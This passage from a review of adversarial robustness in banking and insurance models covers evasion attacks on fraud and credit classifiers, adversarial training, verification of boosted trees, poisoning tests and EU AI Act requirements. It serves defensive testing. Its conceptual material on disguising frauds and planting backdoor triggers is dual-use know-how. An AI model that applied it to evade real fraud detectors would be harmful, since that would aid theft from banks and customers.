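| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

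Clipping moves any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. It can hardly stop an attack that moves each field by 0.1 standard deviations, since most altered values stay well within the limit. It also cuts genuine extremes, such as a very large payment, down to the limit, and these may be signs of fraud. This would explain why clipping made two of the payment models clearly worse.

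Adversarial training did best on all three datasets with constraints. On Lending Club and IEEE-CIS, however, the defended network scored higher under attack than the undefended one did on clean data (0.316 against 0.308, and 0.453 against 0.433). The defended network may be better on clean data too, but the paper doesn't report its clean scores. It may also have learned to recognise the attack.

The second explanation has support from Niewzwaag and colleagues, who found the same effect in a much stronger form. They trained three kinds of model on Lending Club data and limited the attacks to fields that an applicant could influence, such as income and existing debt. Besides gradient attacks, they used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the cut-off, and a crude attack that sets some fields to their minimum or maximum. These are the ROC AUC results for a Transformer:

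| Training | Clean data | Gradient-sign step | DeepFool | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| With gradient-sign examples | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| With all the attacks | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

ROC AUC rose from 0.901 to 0.980, although an attack should not make defaults easier to predict. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the gradient attacks shift the fields by a fixed amount, which the trained model learns to detect. Their tables also show that the gradient attacks did not change the share of repaid loans classified correctly. This suggests that the attacks altered only the loans that ended in default, so any sign of tampering indicated a default.

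A real borrower could change the fields by other amounts, and the advantage would disappear. Against extreme values, the model did slightly worse after training on gradient-sign examples than after ordinary training. Training on all the attacks gave more balanced results.

The clean ROC AUC of 0.905 is suspiciously high, because other models described here reach only about 0.72 on Lending Club data. One of the fields may partly reveal the outcome. But the same pattern appeared on loans from Prosper, another lending platform, where the models predicted less well.

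In FraudBench, CAPGD generated the adversarial examples for both training and testing, and it pushes good and bad loans in opposite directions. A network could learn to tell the loans apart by the direction of the change. Attacking the defended network with a different method, and altering only the bad loans, would show how much of its score reflects real protection.

### Why did the ensemble collapse?

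The ensemble's result on IEEE-CIS is hard to reconcile with the others. Under C2, the network alone kept a PR-AUC of 0.412, while the ensemble that contains it fell to 0.030, below the chance level of 0.035. Square Attack, which had no constraints and no frozen fields, left the same ensemble higher, at 0.063.

Suppose the ensemble's three models assign a fraudulent transaction fraud probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for an average of 0.8. If the attack lowers only the network's 0.7 to 0.65, the average falls only to about 0.78. To push the ensemble below chance, the attack must have greatly shifted the output of XGBoost, the logistic regression or both, using only the few fields that C2 leaves open. That is possible if those two models depend heavily on a field such as the payment amount.

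The ensemble may also have faced a different attack from the network. CAPGD can't calculate gradients through XGBoost, and Zeng and colleagues don't explain how they attacked an ensemble that includes it. Scoring each member separately on the same altered payments would distinguish the two explanations. If XGBoost were responsible, this would be the benchmark's most important result for banks. For now, these figures aren't a good reason for a bank to reject ensembles.

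### A budget without prices and data without dates

A limit of 0.1 standard deviations per field treats all changes as equally hard. It also lets the attacker change every open field at once by the full amount. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a comparison of attacks on tabular data, found that attacks with this kind of limit succeed more often than attacks that limit the total distance, but make less subtle changes. Zeng and colleagues describe their budget as a first stress test and suggest adding limits based on money and profit.

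They also treat each dataset as a fixed table and split it at random, so the training set can contain payments made after those in the test set. A bank's detector has to classify new payments using only earlier ones. Because fraud changes over time, a random split can make both the original model and its defences look better than they would be in use. Melo and colleagues found that their defended payment models did worse on later payments than the tuning results had suggested.

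## A procedure for testing robustness in banking and insurance

Each published experiment depends on an assumption that may not hold at a particular bank or insurer, so an institution cannot simply copy one to test its own model. The table lists the weakest assumption in each experiment.

| Study | Attacker's access | What may change | Main metric | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fursov and colleagues, transaction histories | a substitute model, or white-box | added or replaced transactions | share of predictions changed | every changed label helps the attacker |
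| Zaytsev and colleagues, tournament | white-box at first, later none | code and amount of ten past transactions | ROC AUC | the attacker can rewrite the bank's records |
| Kühlem and colleagues, insurance | write access to training data | planted records and their labels | prediction for records with the trigger | public data of unknown origin resemble an insurer's |
| Simonetto and colleagues, credit scoring | white-box | fields the lender does not control | share of bad loans caught | distance measures how hard a change is |
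| Melo and colleagues, card payments | the model's scores | amount, time, place and card | partial ROC AUC | hundreds of free trials per payment |
| Kireev and colleagues, priced attacks | the model's scores | fields with a price | success rate and profit | the prices are roughly right |
| Djilani and colleagues, pretrained models | weights and context | fields the lender does not control | share of bad loans caught | the attacker knows the lender's context |
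| Zeng and colleagues, fraud benchmark | white-box, or scores only | every open field, by up to 0.1 standard deviations | PR-AUC and valid flips | all changes are equally hard |

A procedure that avoids most of these weaknesses has eight steps:

1. Name the attacker and the wrong decision that would profit them.
2. List the fields they can change and the rules every record must satisfy.
3. Alter the raw records and recompute all features that depend on them.
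4. Separate training and test data by time and by client.
5. Combine gradient, search and black-box attacks, with random changes as a control.
6. Attack the whole system, including its defences.
7. Test poisoning separately.
8. Report performance with and without the attack, the feasibility of the altered records, and the money lost.

### The attacker and the fields

An example in *TabAttackBench* shows what goes wrong without the first two steps. The attack changes the model's prediction for a German loan application from "no default" to "default" by raising the amount from 2,384 to 4,606 marks, extending the term from 24 to 31.3 months and lowering the applicant's age from 64 to 58.6. No applicant would want this result, and no applicant could become younger to achieve it.

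Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei (2019), in *Adversarial Training of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, considered only the error that profits the attacker. Their model predicts from census data whether a person earns over $50,000, and the attacker is someone who earns less and wants to qualify for a loan. A rule for each field sets the size of a step, the number of units it uses from the attacker's budget, and the most units the attacker may use on that field. For example, adding four working hours a week uses 4 units, up to a total of 8, and adding $500 of capital gains uses 50 units, up to 250. An attacker with a budget of 15 units can therefore exaggerate their hours but not their capital gains. A bank could write its own list of mutable fields in the same form.

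The direction of the attack also determines which metric gets worse. Under the strongest attack, the precision of ordinary boosted trees fell from 0.763 to 0.625, which means that wrong approvals nearly doubled. Recall stayed at 0.635 because the attack did not change the records of people who really qualified. In a fraud model, where the attacker wants a fraud to pass as legitimate, recall falls instead.

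The third step matters most for payments, because lowering one amount also changes the sums and averages for later payments on the same card.

### Separating data by time and by client

The test payments should all be later than the training payments, as they would be when the model is in use. A gap should also separate the two periods, because customers may take weeks to report a fraud. For loans, the gap has to be much longer, since a default can take a year or more to appear.

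Separating clients prevents a different error. If payments from one stolen card appear in both the training and test sets, the model may recognise the card and seem better at detecting fraud than it is. A single card can also account for many of the frauds in a test, so 30 successful attacks may be little more than one attack repeated. However, a bank knows most of its clients, and removing them all from the test would make fraud detection look harder than it is. It is better to report results for known and new clients separately.

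The data used to simulate the attacker should also be separate from the bank's training data. A substitute model trained on the bank's own training data simulates an attacker who has stolen that data. To simulate an ordinary outsider, testers should train the substitute on older records from other clients or on public data.

### Combining attacks

Different attacks fail on different models, so one failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. Rajhans and Khawarev retrained tree ensembles after adding Square Attack examples equal to 25% of the original training set. XGBoost became harder to fool with Square Attack but slightly easier to fool with ZOO, which had barely affected the original model. A bank that retested only with Square Attack would have missed the increased vulnerability to ZOO.

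The bank should count a record as vulnerable if any attack succeeds on it. Suppose a search disguises 13 of 40 detected frauds, and an attack transferred from a substitute model disguises 9, including 4 that the search also disguised. Together they disguise 18. Reporting only the better attack would miss 5 of these.

Success rates should cover only records that the model classified correctly before the attack. *TabAttackBench* counts every wrong prediction after the attack as a success, even if it was already wrong before. On a dataset of software defects, logistic regression was wrong on 19.25% of the records without an attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest successful change, had no effect on this model and made an average change of zero, but its published success rate is also 19.25%.

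Testing a model with random changes helps show whether an attack succeeds because it is well designed or because the model is fragile. On the same data, random noise raised a neural network's error rate from 19% to 66%, more than the Carlini-Wagner attack did. A high attack success rate on that network would be weak evidence of how much skill an attacker needs.

As in the tests on loan networks, a larger budget sometimes made an attack less successful. In *TabAttackBench*, one version of PGD fooled a Transformer on nearly every record of a physics dataset, but its success rate fell to about 40% as the budget grew because its steps became too large. Reducing the step size and doubling the number of steps to 20 solved the problem. An evaluator who sees such a drop should fix the attack before drawing conclusions about the model.

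### Attacking the defence

An attacker who learns that a bank uses a filter will look for changes that pass it. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) note in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* that stronger attacks later broke many sophisticated defences for neural networks. They add that a defence can appear to work because it hides the gradients an attack needs, and that attacks that don't use gradients often succeed against such a defence.

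The attack should target the decision of the bank's complete system. If a filter removes suspicious transactions, the search should discard any change that the filter would catch. If the system clips extreme values, the attack should score each candidate after clipping. It should try to change the combined score of an ensemble, or the average score of a randomised defence over many random draws. This extra work is necessary because an attack can become much harder to detect while losing little of its effect, as Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues showed with their attack on time-series detectors.

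The evaluator should know how the defence works, even if real attackers probably would not. A second test without that knowledge can then show how much protection secrecy adds, and so how much of it the bank would lose if the details leaked.

### Proving that boosted trees are safe

A model that withstands every attack tried might still be vulnerable to another. Andriushchenko and Hein explain that attacks give a lower bound on the worst-case error rate, while proofs of robustness give an upper bound. Software can sometimes provide such proofs for boosted trees.

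The simplest case is an ensemble of stumps, which are trees with only one split. In the earlier example, one stump added 0.6 to the risk score if the applicant's income was below 40,000 and subtracted 0.4 otherwise. The other added 0.5 if the applicant had more than eight open accounts and subtracted 0.3 otherwise. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose total is above zero, and applicants can lie about their income but not their accounts.

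| Refused applicant | True score | Lowest score after a lie about income | Can the lie succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 35,000, five accounts | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 | −0.4 − 0.3 = −0.7 | yes |
| Income 35,000, nine accounts | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1 | no |

No false income can get the second applicant approved. The calculation is exact because each stump uses a single field, so the lender can find the worst value for each field separately and add the results. Andriushchenko and Hein show that this takes little time even for large ensembles of stumps. For deeper trees, their fast method gives only a bound.

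Exact checks on deeper trees are harder because the worst value of one field can depend on another. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) shows that, for K trees with up to n leaves each and d fields, the computation grows at most in proportion to n^K or (2Kn)^d, whichever is smaller. For 100 trees with eight leaves each, n^K is about 2 × 10^90. If only three fields can change, (2Kn)^d is about 4 billion, so a short list of mutable fields can make an otherwise impossible check practical.

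*Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* describes how to use such a list. If an applicant is 55 and cannot change their age, the software removes every branch that applies only to people under 50. It then searches the smaller trees until it finds an adversarial example, determines that none exists, or times out. The paper fixes some fields only to save time, so it treats a failure to find an example in the smaller trees as inconclusive. But if the fixed fields are exactly the ones the attacker cannot change, a determination that none exists means that attacker has no adversarial example.

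A robustness proof covers only the changes that the check lets an attacker make. For example, a thief cannot edit a card's 24-hour total directly but can change it by lowering a payment, so a check that holds the total fixed proves nothing about that thief. Leaving out a domain constraint is less serious, because the check then covers impossible records as well as possible ones. Its proofs remain valid, but some of the attacks it finds may be impossible.

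When an exact check times out, a bank can instead calculate a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) describes an earlier method for doing this. If the attacker's budget is 0.05, a bound of 0.08 shows that the record is safe, but a bound of 0.03 doesn't show whether it is. The method can also stall after a few steps on large ensembles.

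*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) trains "large-spread" ensembles, which keep the thresholds for the same field in different trees far apart. A small change to a field therefore cannot affect several trees at once, which makes robustness fast to check. A bank would have to measure how much this restriction reduces accuracy on its own data.

All these checks test one record at a time. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count the regions of the input space where changing chosen fields can change the decision. The trees' thresholds divide the input space into these regions, and the score is constant within each one. The stump example has four regions, and a lie about income can change the decision in the two with eight accounts or fewer.

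However, their formal count uses a minimum change in the score, and a lie about income shifts the score by 1.0 in all four regions. A lender should count only shifts that cross its cut-off and weight each region by its number of applicants, because some regions may contain no applicants. The experiments covered ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6, so the method may not yet be practical for the largest models in use.

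### Does it matter if a change is noticeable?

A model usually scores a card payment without anyone looking at it, so a strange record hurts the thief only if an automatic check rejects it. Imperceptibility matters more for large loan applications and insurance claims that an employee reads, and for payments that the bank selects for review.

*TabAttackBench* compares five white-box attacks on four models and eleven datasets, using four measures of how noticeable the changes are. They are of unequal use to a bank:

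| Measure | Definition | Use in finance |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Euclidean distance from the original | limited, because a free change can be large and an expensive one small |
| Sparsity | share of columns changed | a rough guide to cost if it counts original fields |
| Deviation | share of altered records that are statistical outliers | relevant if the bank screens for outliers |
| Sensitivity | total change in numerical fields, each divided by its standard deviation | reveals large changes in fields that normally vary little |

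By these measures, DeepFool offered the best balance between success and subtlety.

The measures need a baseline from genuine records. On the census data, the Carlini-Wagner attack barely changed the records for one network, yet 16% of them counted as outliers. About the same share of genuine records must therefore count as outliers, and a bank that rejected them all would turn away many honest customers.

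The benchmark's combined score is a harmonic mean, so one low value can pull it down. Gradient-sign attacks on a Transformer changed only 5% of the columns in the census data, but almost every altered record was an outlier. The published formula gives these attacks a combined score of about 0.16, where 1 is the most noticeable, even though a bank with an outlier filter would catch nearly all of them.

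Most of the attacks left category columns unchanged, but PGD changed about half of them. The benchmark attributes this to PGD's projection step, but PGD's random starting point is a simpler explanation, because random noise also changed about half of all columns. Many of these changes probably produced fractions that no application form could contain. For most financial models, it is more useful to ask whether a change is possible, affordable and able to pass the existing checks. For cases that people review, the bank could mix altered records with genuine ones and measure how many of the altered records its reviewers catch.

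### Testing poisoning

A model can resist every evasion attack in the test and still contain a backdoor, because these attacks are unlikely to find the trigger by chance. The bank therefore needs to plant known triggers in a copy of its training data, retrain the model and measure how often the triggers work. It should count only cases where the attacker gains, such as frauds that pass as legitimate, and compare that count with the clean model's on the same records.

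The amount of planted data should match what each source could supply. A broker may be able to add 30 policies but not change anyone else's, while a payment fraudster can only add frauds that the bank missed. For models that the bank retrains regularly, the test should cover several rounds of retraining, with labels arriving as late as they do in practice.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank tests its fraud detector on 10,000 payments, of which 50 are fraudulent. The detector catches 40 of the 50 and raises 60 false alarms. The combined attacks then get 18 of those 40 past the detector by changing them into other payments that a thief could really make. Recall falls from 0.80 to 0.44, but accuracy falls by only 0.18 percentage points.

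The bank also tests a version with adversarial training. Each missed fraud costs €300 without an attack and €250 when disguised, because the thief has to lower the amount to disguise it. Investigating an alarm costs €10. All figures are invented.

| | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Defended, no attack | Defended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 40 | 22 | 38 | 34 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
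| False alarms | 60 | 60 | 160 | 160 |
| Accuracy | 99.30% | 99.12% | 98.28% | 98.24% |
| Fraud losses | €3,000 | €7,500 | €3,600 | €4,600 |
| Cost of alarms | €1,000 | €820 | €1,980 | €1,940 |
| Total cost | €4,000 | €8,320 | €5,580 | €6,540 |

The ordinary model is more accurate than the defended model even under attack, although it catches 12 fewer frauds. Which model costs less depends on how many fraudsters adapt to the detector. The defended model costs €1,580 more if none do and €1,780 less if all do, so it saves money only if more than 47% of them adapt.

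With only 40 detected frauds, the true share that the attacks can disguise could plausibly be anywhere between 30% and 60%. If the detector uses boosted trees, an exact check might prove that 15 of the 22 remaining frauds cannot be disguised, and time out on the other seven. Recall on these payments under the worst possible attack would then be between 0.30 and 0.44.

The best choice of defence can depend on how much each kind of error costs. Calzavara and colleagues preferred their own form of adversarial training because it had the best F1 score under attack. An older method, adversarial boosting, approved fewer qualified people (50.5% compared with 66.3%) but, based on the published precision and recall, made about 69% fewer wrong approvals. It would therefore be the better choice whenever a wrong approval costs more than about two-thirds of the profit on a correct one, and a defaulted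 loan usually costs far more than that.

Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting PR-AUC with and without the attack, the share of altered records that are valid, the number of valid flips, and the share of all flips that are valid. A bank should also report the financial loss, the false-alarm rate, and the number of frauds used to calculate each figure.

### What the rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It calls for measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate, but does not specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum score. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they choose in advance.

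The Act's list of high-risk uses covers only some of the models discussed here:

| Use | High-risk under the Act's list? |
|---|---|
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | yes |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for a person's life or health insurance | yes |
| Pricing motor insurance | no |
| Detecting financial fraud | no, the credit-scoring entry expressly exempts it |
| Detecting false motor claims | not listed |
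| Predicting which clients will leave | not listed |

Under the exemption, Article 15 does not apply to most card-fraud detectors, although they face the most persistent attackers. A bank still has a financial reason to test them.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and for life and health insurance, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

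The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion on AI governance and risk management in August 2025. The opinion is addressed to national supervisors and covers insurance AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, such as motor pricing and claims-fraud models. It explains how existing insurance law applies to AI and calls for safeguards in proportion to the risk, including for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

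Neither the AI Act nor the EIOPA opinion prescribes a particular robustness test, so an insurer could run a weak attack, find no problem and describe its model as tested. Supervisors could make this harder by asking what attacker the test simulated, which fields it could change and whether the attack took the model's defences into account.
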